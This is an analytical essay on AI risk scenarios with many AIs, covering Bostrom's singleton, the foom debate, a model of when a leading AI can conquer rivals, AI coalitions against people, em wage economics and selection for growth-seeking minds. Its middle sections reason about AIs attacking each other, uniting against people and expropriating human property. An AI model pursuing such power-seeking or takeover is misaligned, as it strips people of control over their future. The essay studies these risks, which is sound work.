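# AI risk scenarios with many AIs, from Bostrom and Hanson to gradual loss of human control

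## One dominant AI, many AIs, and how to test a scenario

AI risk scenarios with many AIs, or multipolar scenarios, describe how advanced AI could lead to disaster, or to people permanently losing control of their future, without any single AI taking over the world. One of the oldest, which the economist Robin Hanson began to describe in 1994, is an economy in which software copies of human brains do the work. In a recent one, "gradual disempowerment" (2025), people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them at work, in culture and in government. In the better-known scenario, a single system becomes far more capable than everything else and takes control of the world.

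Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the word singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can ward off any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. An all-powerful AI, a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would all be singletons, and so would even a moral code that spreads everywhere because people benefit from following and enforcing it. According to Bostrom, all of these can solve global coordination problems. For example, a singleton can call off an arms race, which independent states may be unable to do. But if a singleton goes bad, no neighbour remains to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually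 form one.

A multipolar outcome is a future with advanced AI in which no single power controls the world. The reading notes *Superintelligence 17* point out that it may come about by itself, or people may aim for it because they think it safer. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world, which would turn a multipolar world into a singleton. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It could last days or decades, and for a long time most of the debate about whether there would be one dominant AI or many was about how long takeoff would last.

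### Why takeoff speed seemed to settle the number of AIs

Bostrom connected the speed of AI progress to the size of the leader's advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Grace (2014) summarised the reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*. In the historical examples, rivals trailed the leading project by a few months to a few years. The advantage this gives the leader depends on how fast the technology improves. If capability doubles every $T$ months, a leader that is $L$ months ahead is $2^{L/T}$ times as capable as its follower. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, which is enough to sell a better product, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week.

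Bostrom took the fast case seriously because, past a crossover point, AI would do most of the work of improving AI. Smarter AI would be better at that work, so progress would accelerate. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. The leader's advantage would narrow if its ideas leaked to rivals or a government seized its gains.

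The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose dissent Grace printed next to her summary, found this unpersuasive. He argued that new technologies normally spread, that a small group usually gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it, and that the rest of the world together does research faster than any one team. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely. Grace noted another gap in the argument. AI could outproduce all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because its copies might work for many different owners.

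The inference from slow takeoff to many AIs can also fail. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that one project can win even when progress is continuous. The formula above shows one way this could happen. If capability doubles every three months for several years, a project with a three-year lead is about 4,000 times as capable as its follower.

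### The 2008 debate

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated the same question six years before Bostrom's book, on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the posts. "Foom" meant a fast, local leap in which one AI becomes far smarter than anything around it. In Yudkowsky's definition, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, this takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

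Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff build tools that help them build better tools. Meanwhile they sell almost nothing and keep the main improvements to themselves, until their costs are so low that they can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson knew of one person, Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools faster, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because effective tools also take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

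Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to weak feedback. He argued that throughout history, whatever did the improving, first natural selection and later human brains, barely changed itself. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains stay the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part. His example was a labourer with a wheelbarrow. If the labourer moves at constant speed, $dx/dt = c$, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, $dx/dt = kx$, the distance grows exponentially. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI cannot usefully improve itself below some threshold of ability, but above it, self-improvement accelerates rapidly, which he called "foom".

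Hanson tested this against the historical record. If changes to the improver matter most, the great jumps in growth should have followed inventions like writing and science. He thought they had not, since farming probably came from accumulated skill with plants and animals, and industry from networks of specialists. He added that an AI that can change its own design may not have the wisdom to change it well. Yudkowsky answered that he meant how fast better designs arise, which population and output measure poorly. That may be right, but it leaves much less history to test his theory against.

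Hanson listed factors that decide how far the winner of a technology race pulls ahead: whether quality depends on a few crucial design choices or many small ones, how much rivals learn of one another's work, and whether winning once makes it easier to win again. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson saw no reason to think AIs had more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools, and they did not resolve this disagreement.

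Hanson and Yudkowsky met again for a live debate in June 2011. Afterward, Hanson wrote in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that he still thought it quite unlikely that one team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. He later restated his reasons in *Foom Debate, Again*. World growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and each time more people shared in the gains than the time before. He called this pattern a "useful if weak" guide to the next jump, which is about as much as three cases can support.

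### What a three-month lead is worth

In late 2026, the field looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's, with several firms close together in the lead. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported October scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 53 each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a second Anthropic model.

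Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* put it at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones, and Raschka cautioned that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

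These figures do not refute Yudkowsky, since the leap he describes begins only when an AI is good enough at improving itself. A lead of a few months also does not rule out a decisive strategic advantage, because Bostrom had a lead of about that size in mind.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of what a lead is worth, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem: how many superintelligences to expect. In the simplest version there are two power-seeking AIs. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower defends itself as soon as it can. Takeoff takes each of them a time $TT$, and the follower starts later by a lag $LT$. An attack takes $AT$ to plan and carry out, and a defence takes $DT$. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at $TT + AT$ and the defence is ready at $LT + TT + DT$. A single AI remains if

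$$TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad AT < LT + DT.$$

The length of takeoff cancels out when the leader's attack is compared with the follower's defence. This is surprising after Bostrom, but the conflict is smaller than it looks, because an AI that comes out of takeoff more capable needs less time both to attack and to defend. If those two times shrink while the lag between leader and follower stays the same, the leader benefits. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example of the reverse, in which longer times help the follower. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader narrowly wins, because its attack is ready at 100 and the follower's defence at 101. If scarce resources make attack and defence each take half as long again, the attack is ready at 150 and the defence at 126, so the follower survives. They also grant that the shape of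 takeoff would matter if an attack could succeed with some probability instead of simply working or failing.

For example, if the lag is Raschka's 93 days, an attack that takes a month succeeds whatever the follower does, but one that takes 200 days fails if the follower can defend itself in under 107 days. Nobody knows the real values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards short attack times because work on cybersecurity suggests that offence has the advantage, at least while both sides invest little. Their sample probabilities give at least a 92% chance of a single winner for someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days.

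An outcome with many AIs becomes more likely when the model includes more than two AIs. An AI trying to conquer the others must then beat every rival while dividing its resources among the attacks, and one failure may bring retaliation from all the others. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attack, since an AI that may be behind does better to focus on defence. This argument assumes that the AIs cannot avoid a fight by bargaining.

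Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think many AIs would be safer for people than one. If each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI probably wouldn't share them. In a large population, about ten percent of the AIs would, and these could speak up for people and make alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a long war among AIs could kill people as bystanders.

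### Coalition, correlated failure, coordination failure

The ten-percent argument can break down in other ways, and writers on the subject often run them together.

The other ninety percent might unite against people. A coalition is several AIs acting on an agreement, explicit or tacit, that they keep to even when they lose something by doing so. The petrol stations in a small town form a coalition when they all keep their prices high, although any of them could win customers by charging a little less. How separate AIs might come to do this is a large question.

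The ten percent might also never appear, because the calculation treats each AI as a separate draw. AIs built by similar methods may share the same flaw, which would make a thousand of them little safer than one. In a correlated failure, many AIs fail or turn at once because they share a cause or an incentive, without any agreement between them. Stopping the AIs from communicating would not prevent this, just as forbidding pupils to talk would not stop a whole class from giving the same wrong answer in an exam because of a misprint in their textbook.

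Even if every AI is well behaved, AIs could be part of a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties dislike but none can avoid by changing only its own conduct. When the front rows at a concert stand up to see better, the rows behind have to stand too. Everyone ends up standing with the same view as before, and anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. In the AI scenarios, the parties are often people, companies and states, each of which hands more work and more decisions to AI because its rivals do.

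### Three test questions

To find out what a scenario depends on, one can take away one ingredient at a time and ask whether the bad outcome survives.

1. Does it survive if the AIs never agree on anything?
2. Does it survive if every AI is faithful to its owner?
3. Does it survive if competitive pressure disappears?

In the first question, the AIs have no bargains or tacit understandings, but they may still respond alike to the same event, so correlated failures remain possible. In the second, a faithful AI is one that tries to do what its owner or user wants, which researchers call "intent-aligned". A faithful AI can still do harm by serving a dictator or by making mistakes. In the third, no company or state loses anything by waiting, so each can test its systems longer or keep people in charge of a task that a machine does more cheaply.

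The familiar scenario of a takeover by a single AI illustrates the questions. It holds up under the first question, because a lone AI needs no partners. It fails the second, unless the AI's owner wants to rule the world. It probably holds up under the third, though builders in less of a hurry would have more time to notice that something was wrong.

A scenario can fail more than one test. If a company distrusts its AI but releases it anyway, only because a rival is about to release one, the harm would not have happened if the AI had been faithful or if there had been no rival. The tests identify the conditions an outcome depends on, but not which condition would be easiest to remove.

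## Cheap copies and falling wages in Hanson's and Bostrom's economies

In the oldest multipolar scenario, people stop earning wages because machines do the same work for less, and nobody attacks anyone. This threatens human control only if people then lose their property or political power too. Robin Hanson developed the wage argument between 1994 and 2016, and Bostrom used much of it in the chapter on multipolar outcomes in *Superintelligence*. Both thought people could still end up very rich.

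### Copying a contract lawyer

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch is so hard that computers as powerful as a brain will arrive before anyone knows how to make them think. Scientists might then copy a brain instead. They would learn how each small unit of a brain, such as a cell or a synapse, responds to signals, record all the units and connections in one person's brain, and run the result on a computer. They could do this without understanding how the brain thinks, just as programmers can move software to a new kind of machine without understanding how the software works. The copy would behave like the original person. Hanson first called it an upload and later an em, short for emulation.

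Ems affect wages mainly because they are easy to copy. It takes about 25 years to raise and educate a human lawyer, while a new copy of an em lawyer starts work with all the training of the original. The number of lawyers can therefore grow as fast as factories can build computers and investors can pay for them.

Hanson's example is an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. The argument then goes like this:

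1. As long as contract lawyers earn much more than it costs to run an em, a copy can borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the loan and still have enough to live on. Lenders make money, so they finance more copies.
2. Every copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, and their pay falls.
3. Copying stops when the pay only just covers the hardware and the lowest standard of living that any willing em lawyer will accept.
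4. A human contract lawyer who wants the same client has to charge the same fee.

Wages would fall even if most ems refused to take part, because a few willing ones are enough, provided they are too numerous to agree to keep wages high. In the end there are more contract lawyers than ever, but most of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of the new ones are copies of one woman. In trades that no em has learned, investors can pay to train one em and recover the money from its many copies, much as a software company recovers the cost of writing a program.

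Hanson expected delays, partly because early ems would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A million copies of one mind might also be short of new ideas. And people learn most of a job from their colleagues, which takes time.

The argument hardly depends on the copies being emulated brains. A company that has trained an AI model can also run a million copies of it, and it pays for the training only once. If the copies are cheap and can do the whole job, they put the same downward pressure on wages.

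### From the price of a machine to a wage

A person in a competitive market cannot earn more than the rent of an equally productive machine, because the employer would otherwise rent the machine. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a model from 2001, worked out how high that rent is. If the machine costs $P$, the interest rate is $i$ and machine prices fall at a yearly rate $d$, the wage $w$ is

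$$w = (i + d)\,P.$$

Whoever buys the machine gives up the interest the money would have earned, and a year later the machine is worth less because new ones are cheaper. The rent has to cover both losses. Hanson left out wear and tear, and a real owner would also charge for electricity.

As an invented example, suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year, the interest rate is 5%, and machine prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. A machine that can do her job rents each year for 40% of its price, which covers the interest and the fall in its value. When the machine costs $200,000, it rents for $80,000 and her job is safe. Two years later it costs $100,000 and rents for $40,000, so she can keep her job only by accepting $40,000. Eight years after the start, the machine costs $12,500 and the wage is $5,000. Higher interest rates would only delay this. At 45% interest,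 the $12,500 machine would rent for $10,000, but two years later the rent would be $5,000.

Hanson wanted to explain how machines could raise wages for two centuries and then lower them. In the simplest version of his model, output is

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the general level of technology, $L$ is labour, $M$ is ordinary computers and $K$ is all other capital, from factories to education. Labour is the sum of human work and the work of machines intelligent enough to replace people. At first such machines cost too much, so nobody builds them. More factories and better computers then make human work more valuable, and wages rise with output per person. Once an intelligent machine rents for no more than a worker earns, investors start buying, and from then on wages fall along with the price of machines.

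In Hanson's sample calculation, computer prices halve every two years. Before intelligent machines arrive, the world economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. One reason is that investors can then add workers as fast as factories.

A more realistic version ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers take the jobs at the bottom of the ranking first. This raises the wages of people higher up, because each job is worth more when the other jobs are done well. The change could be quick once it reaches the middle of the ranking. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up as in one a quarter of the way up. If output per person grows by 22% a year, computers would go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. Wages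 can therefore rise for a long time before they fall, which makes the theory hard to test in advance.

Wages need not fall if customers insist on human service. In one variant of the model, a small share of work is still reserved for humans, and human wages keep rising with world output. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applied the same reasoning to a whole society. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities once ems of a thousand different people compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. Most of the pay would go to copies of the thousand most productive people. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in his Econlib review, Hanson argues that firms now hire few lawyers compared with janitors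 because lawyers are expensive. Firms in the em economy would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, because a copy of a brilliant em costs no more than a copy of a dull one.

These ems are poor only in that they have little to spare. They work most of the time, but they don't go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Hanson points out that nearly all humans before industrialization lived on similarly low wages. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person. The economy doubles every few weeks, and the era may last a year or two in human time. Ordinary people live comfortably at the edge of em society.

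Hanson expects the share of world income that goes to wages to rise in this economy, while Bostrom expects it to fall to almost nothing. They differ mostly because Hanson counts ems as workers and Bostrom counts AIs as capital. In both scenarios, ordinary people earn almost nothing by working. How they fare depends on whether the machines' earnings go to the machines themselves, to lenders or to owners.

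### Bostrom's horses

In the first half of his chapter on multipolar outcomes, Bostrom assumed that cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly in a lightly regulated economy that protects property well. He compared human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, and owners sold many of them to be made into dog food and glue. The number later recovered to nearly 10 million, mostly because richer Americans took up riding. Bostrom thought that customers might also keep wanting human artists, athletes and leaders, but he doubted that this preference would be widespread if the machines were much better.

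The economist Wassily Leontief had made the same comparison in the early 1980s, around the time US unemployment passed 10%. According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, unemployment has mostly stayed far below that level since, median real wages have not fallen, and most economists now scoff at the analogy. But the history of horses shows that such a record proves little. In 1910, after decades of rapid technological progress, farms, transport and armies still depended on horses, yet over the next fifty years the American horse population fell by 85%.

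Unlike horses, people own capital and can vote for governments that tax it. Bostrom relies mostly on these two differences in his more hopeful passages, and they matter even if wages fall as far as he and Hanson expect.

### Whether full automation must lower wages

Tyler Cowen, another economist, expects machines to keep complementing people. In a talk quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, he predicted that those who work well with machines will become extremely rich and employ others as coaches, companions and other personal helpers.

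The economist Philip Trammell analysed how full automation would affect wages in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Trammell defines full automation as the point at which AI and robots can make everything people consume, from inputs that now cost less than the human labour they replace. Almost every economic model implies that output then rises greatly and labour's share of it falls greatly. Total wages are output multiplied by labour's share, so they can rise or fall. If output grows 20-fold and labour's share drops from 60% to 6%, workers together earn twice as much as before. If the share drops to 1%, they earn a third of what they did.

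Which of these happens depends partly on whether robots get in one another's way. Let $K$ be capital, including robots, $L$ human labour, and $A$ and $B$ the productivity of each. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, and twice as much capital and labour produces twice as much output, then

$$Y = AK + BL.$$

One more worker adds $B$ to output however many robots there are, so wages stay the same. But if doubling all inputs less than doubles output, for example because land is scarce, $Y = \sqrt{AK + BL}$ is a better model. Each additional robot then reduces how much one more worker adds, so wages fall. In a third case, robots can make everything without help but people still complement them a little, as in $Y = (\sqrt{AK} + \sqrt{BL})^2$. More robots then raise wages, although labour's share of output still shrinks.

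Trammell argues that, without crowding, a kilowatt-hour of electricity will be expensive if a robot can use it to do a person's work, because the owners of power plants will charge for what it can produce. This is his answer to the common worry that nobody will pay people a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour. In Hanson's formula, the rent of the machine may stay high, and it falls only if robots get cheap compared with the things they produce. Hanson built this into his model because computer prices had long been falling faster than other prices, but it may not hold for everything a robot needs.

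Trammell also found that wages can fall without crowding. If robots improve much faster than the tools people use, investors put their money into robots and leave workers with few tools.

An essay from Epoch AI uses similar theory but reaches a gloomier conclusion. It estimates the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years (before 2045) and 2 in 3 within 100 years. In the short run, wages could fall if AIs multiply faster than the roads, factories and other equipment that make labour productive. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but nobody could double the American railway network that fast. However, AIs could also speed up construction and invention, which might keep wages rising for many years.

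In the long run, the author expects invention to slow down. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about $10^{129}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth must therefore slow eventually, but that could easily be thousands of years away, so the 100-year estimate is mostly a matter of judgement. Once invention slows, land and energy would be the limit, and an AI that needs less energy than a person for the same work could get by on a wage too low to buy a person's food.

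Trammell thinks crowding is weak under present conditions because owners of natural resources receive only a small share of income. That small share is good evidence about an economy a few times the size of today's, but much weaker evidence about one with trillions of digital workers, where land and energy could be far scarcer.

Comparative advantage, a common reply to all this, guarantees some gain from trade but not a wage that someone can live on, as the Epoch AI essay points out. The principle is that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because there is only one of her and her time is worth more in court. But if she can rent a second copy of herself for less than the secretary's wage, she will have the copy do the typing.

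Labour's share of income is less disputed than the future of wages. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that the share will probably approach zero, but takes no position on whether wages will rise. The share may matter more than wages for human control. If all human work made up a thousandth of the economy, a strike would threaten almost nobody, even if the workers were well paid.

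### American jobs in late 2026

Recent labour data show some signs of trouble for office workers, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, summarised a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its 2005–19 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from slower hiring, and little of it from layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the broader economy had hardly changed.

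The researchers named AI as only one possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US aims to help workers adapt to AI and that its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. The size of the gap also depends on the baseline trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon used 2015–19, when white-collar employment grew by 1.9% a year, and found about twice as many missing jobs.

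Edlich and Slok (2026) found a different pattern in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. Working for the investment firm Apollo, they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. In the occupations that use it most, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable loss of jobs. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, and there was no significant effect for top earners. One study finds too few office jobs, and the other finds slower wage growth, mostly for people who earn little. Both may be right, since they cover different periods and groups, but together they don't clearly show AI replacing workers.

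Other news was good. Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* for September includes an *Economist* headline about an "AI jobs boom" and a *Wall Street Journal* headline about an unusually strong job market for Americans without degrees.

None of this tests Hanson's theory very well. In his model, most people's wages keep rising until machines do a large share of all jobs, so both he and his critics would expect a healthy labour market in 2026. A broad fall in wages while the economy grew unusually fast would be much better evidence for his theory.

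### Living off capital

If wages disappeared, people could still receive income from capital they own. Bostrom noted that owners of capital have long received about 30% of world income and workers the other 70%. If machines did all the work, owners would receive nearly all income, and total income would be far larger. Suppose that output grows 1,000-fold and people own only 1% of the economy's capital. If income follows ownership, they would together receive ten times today's world income.

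Caplan wrote on Econlib (2011) that he and Hanson had agreed in conversation that humans and robots would both earn subsistence wages, but humans would also own land, capital and robots. Caplan summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who expected growing populations to get richer, and Thomas Malthus, who expected them to stay poor. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* objected that the real division is between capital and labour, with plenty for owners and subsistence for workers, as Karl Marx forecast.

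The objection matters because many people own nothing. Even in rich Denmark and Sweden, Bostrom notes, 30% of the population report debts larger than their assets. Some people would have pensions, and others could live on charity, since a tiny fraction of such enormous fortunes would support many people. He also thinks one country could pay everyone in the world a generous income with no larger a share of its budget than many countries now spend on foreign aid.

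In 1994, Hanson advised people to diversify by buying shares and property and, if possible, selling part of their future wages in exchange for other assets. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax ems rather than ban them, and to give the money to those who would otherwise lose. The sociologist James Hughes found this much too relaxed. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hughes asked for a guaranteed basic income and said that owning some mutual funds would not stop unaccountable elites from deciding his future. Hanson replied that it was unclear whom to help, because the ems with the most copies would be the poorest if each copy were counted separately, but the richest if each family of copies were counted as one. If copies were counted separately, a tax on ems would take from the poor to pay richer humans.

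In Bostrom's analysis, digital minds could double in number within minutes. If every new mind gets an equal payment from a common fund, those who copy themselves most will soon use up the fund, and everyone will end up at subsistence. If parents have to provide for their copies out of their own property, families that limit their copying can stay rich. Paying a basic income only to humans would avoid the problem, as long as humans still decide who is eligible.

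Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, made the economists' version of Hughes's complaint. They regard income distribution as the main economic challenge of AI. Everyone shares in the gains automatically only in an ideal economy, where people can insure themselves against an innovation before knowing whether it will help or hurt them. No such insurance exists. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote that economists make it too easy for themselves if they show that progress can benefit everybody without explaining how to make that happen. Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, continues the argument in response to an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which claimed that labour's share of income will go to zero and that extreme inequality will follow unless there is a global tax on capital.

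Timing could be a problem too. Thousand-fold growth takes ten doublings, which is 15 years at the pace of Hanson's 2001 model but 160 years at the earlier pace of one doubling every 16 years. Caplan considered very fast growth the least believable part of *The Age of Em*, because zoning laws and scarce land and resources would slow it. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before farming and industry. If Hanson is right about wages and Caplan is right about growth, many people would lose their wages long before their investments could replace them.

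### Why machines might leave human property alone

Owning capital helps only if others respect the ownership. In 1994 Hanson asked what would happen if ems refused to repay their loans and seized everything else. He compared this to short people killing all the tall people. They could do it if they coordinated, but many have tall friends, and those who are blond might fear that blond people would be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters, so he wanted ems to live among people and use the same banks and markets. In *The Age of Em* he added shared courts and political systems. An em that relies on the same courts as a human pensioner has a reason to oppose confiscating the pensioner's shares, because its own savings could be taken next.

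Hanson thought a similar argument applied to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. He also warned against treating ems as property, which is how companies treat AI systems today. This matters only if these systems have wishes that conflict with being owned.

Caplan, in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, objected that ems live too fast for this to be reassuring, since they would experience thousands of years in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he argued, the chance would be around 40% per human year. That figure follows if about a hundred generations pass in that year, since $1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era.

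Caplan's calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent. That may be too pessimistic, because generations that grow up under the same laws and customs are likely to behave alike, so a hundred of them may add little to the risk from the first few. But the general point holds, because human institutions have protected property for a few centuries at best without a revolution or a conquest, and ems would live through that much time in months.

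People could also lose their position without any theft. Bostrom expected machines to earn higher returns than human investors, because a machine can supply both the money and the skill to use it. The share of the economy that machines own would then approach 100%, even if human wealth keeps growing. In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared human owners to landed aristocrats. Britain's landowners kept their estates through the Industrial Revolution, but industry and trade grew much faster than farm rents, and industrialists and merchants gradually became more powerful than the landowners.

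Caplan considers such worries silly. General Motors shareholders control the company without assembling any cars, and he sees no reason to pity them. But shareholders can replace a disobedient manager because human judges and police will enforce their decision. If machines did those jobs too, ownership would protect people only as long as the machines obeyed the law. Governments that no longer depended on human taxpayers might also care less about what happens to people.

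### Applying the test questions

The fall in wages depends on the AIs not coordinating, because ems who acted together could refuse to work for less, as members of a trade union do. Hanson argues that seizing human property, by contrast, would take coordination among many ems, so ruling out agreements removes much of that danger. Machines' wealth could still outgrow that of human owners without any agreement, if the machines earned higher returns.

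Wages would still fall if every AI were faithful to its owner, because a machine that works for $5,000 a year pushes wages down just as far whether or not it is faithful. But faithful AIs would help people who own something. As Bostrom observed, an owner could let such an AI manage her savings and earn the same return as any machine. People without capital would be in danger, and their fate would depend on the owners and on governments. The question of faithfulness to an owner doesn't fit ems well, because an em is a copy of a person with its own plans and may have no owner.

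The scenario depends mostly on competitive pressure. Without it, employers could keep human workers at their old wages without losing business to a cheaper rival, and governments could limit copying without falling behind their neighbours. Hanson accepted that strong global coordination could keep em wages up, but thought it would require intense surveillance, because a single secret computer centre could hold a great many workers.

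## Whether competition favours systems that only seek to grow

In Hanson's economy, copies compete until they earn little more than they cost to run. Competition could also change what kinds of minds there are. Suppose some systems put everything they earn into making more systems like themselves, while others spend part of it on music, friendship or looking after people. If both kinds copy themselves and compete for the same resources, the first kind grows faster and its share rises, even if nobody wants this or attacks anyone. Much of the dispute is about how much caring about something besides growth slows a system's growth.

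### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued against assuming that evolution leads to better things. Evolution has produced consciousness and language, but that may have been luck, and even a reliable trend can end. He described two ways life could keep getting more complex and still lose everything people care about.

In the first, people upload their minds and make many copies. Researchers then learn to split minds into modules, for instance for arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload can rent a better arithmetic module instead of doing arithmetic itself, and can even hire an "executive-module" to run its personal life. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, so they lose ground to those who outsource it. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which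 nobody is conscious. Bostrom returned to this scenario in *Superintelligence* and called it "a Disneyland without children".

The most efficient combination of modules might be roughly a human mind, because a mathematics module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside. Bostrom saw no strong reason to expect this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy or rewire at will.

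In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. The fittest workers might spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks that improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

People today spend a lot of time on things that do not help them multiply, which seems to contradict both scenarios. Bostrom thought this was temporary. Few men donate as much sperm as they can to sperm banks, though this would maximise their number of children, because human desires evolved under different conditions and have not yet adapted. Human reproduction is also slow compared with copying an upload. Play and music might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, but more direct evidence could replace such displays. Lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and future minds could let an auditor inspect them directly.

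Bostrom did not think anyone could simply prevent growth-minded types from arising. Error-correcting codes can stop random copying mistakes, but learning and new combinations of modules can still produce new motives. Some people alive today would also give up their leisure for more copies of themselves. Society would therefore have to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of minds people value. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he concluded that only a singleton could control evolution. He granted that a singleton might also make oppression worldwide and permanent. He did not claim that either scenario was the likely outcome, only that nobody had good grounds for ruling them out.

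### Fish farms and lawbreaking agents

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander showed in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* that ordinary people can fall into the same trap. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody cleans up, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farmer runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1. Once every farmer does this, they all earn nothing again. Alexander's remedy for such coordination failures resembled Bostrom's, since he hoped that a superintelligence with human values would end this kind of competition.

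Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the argument to the AI agents that companies are likely to build. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more copies than others. He expects AI agents to meet all three because companies will adapt them to many tasks, base new versions on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

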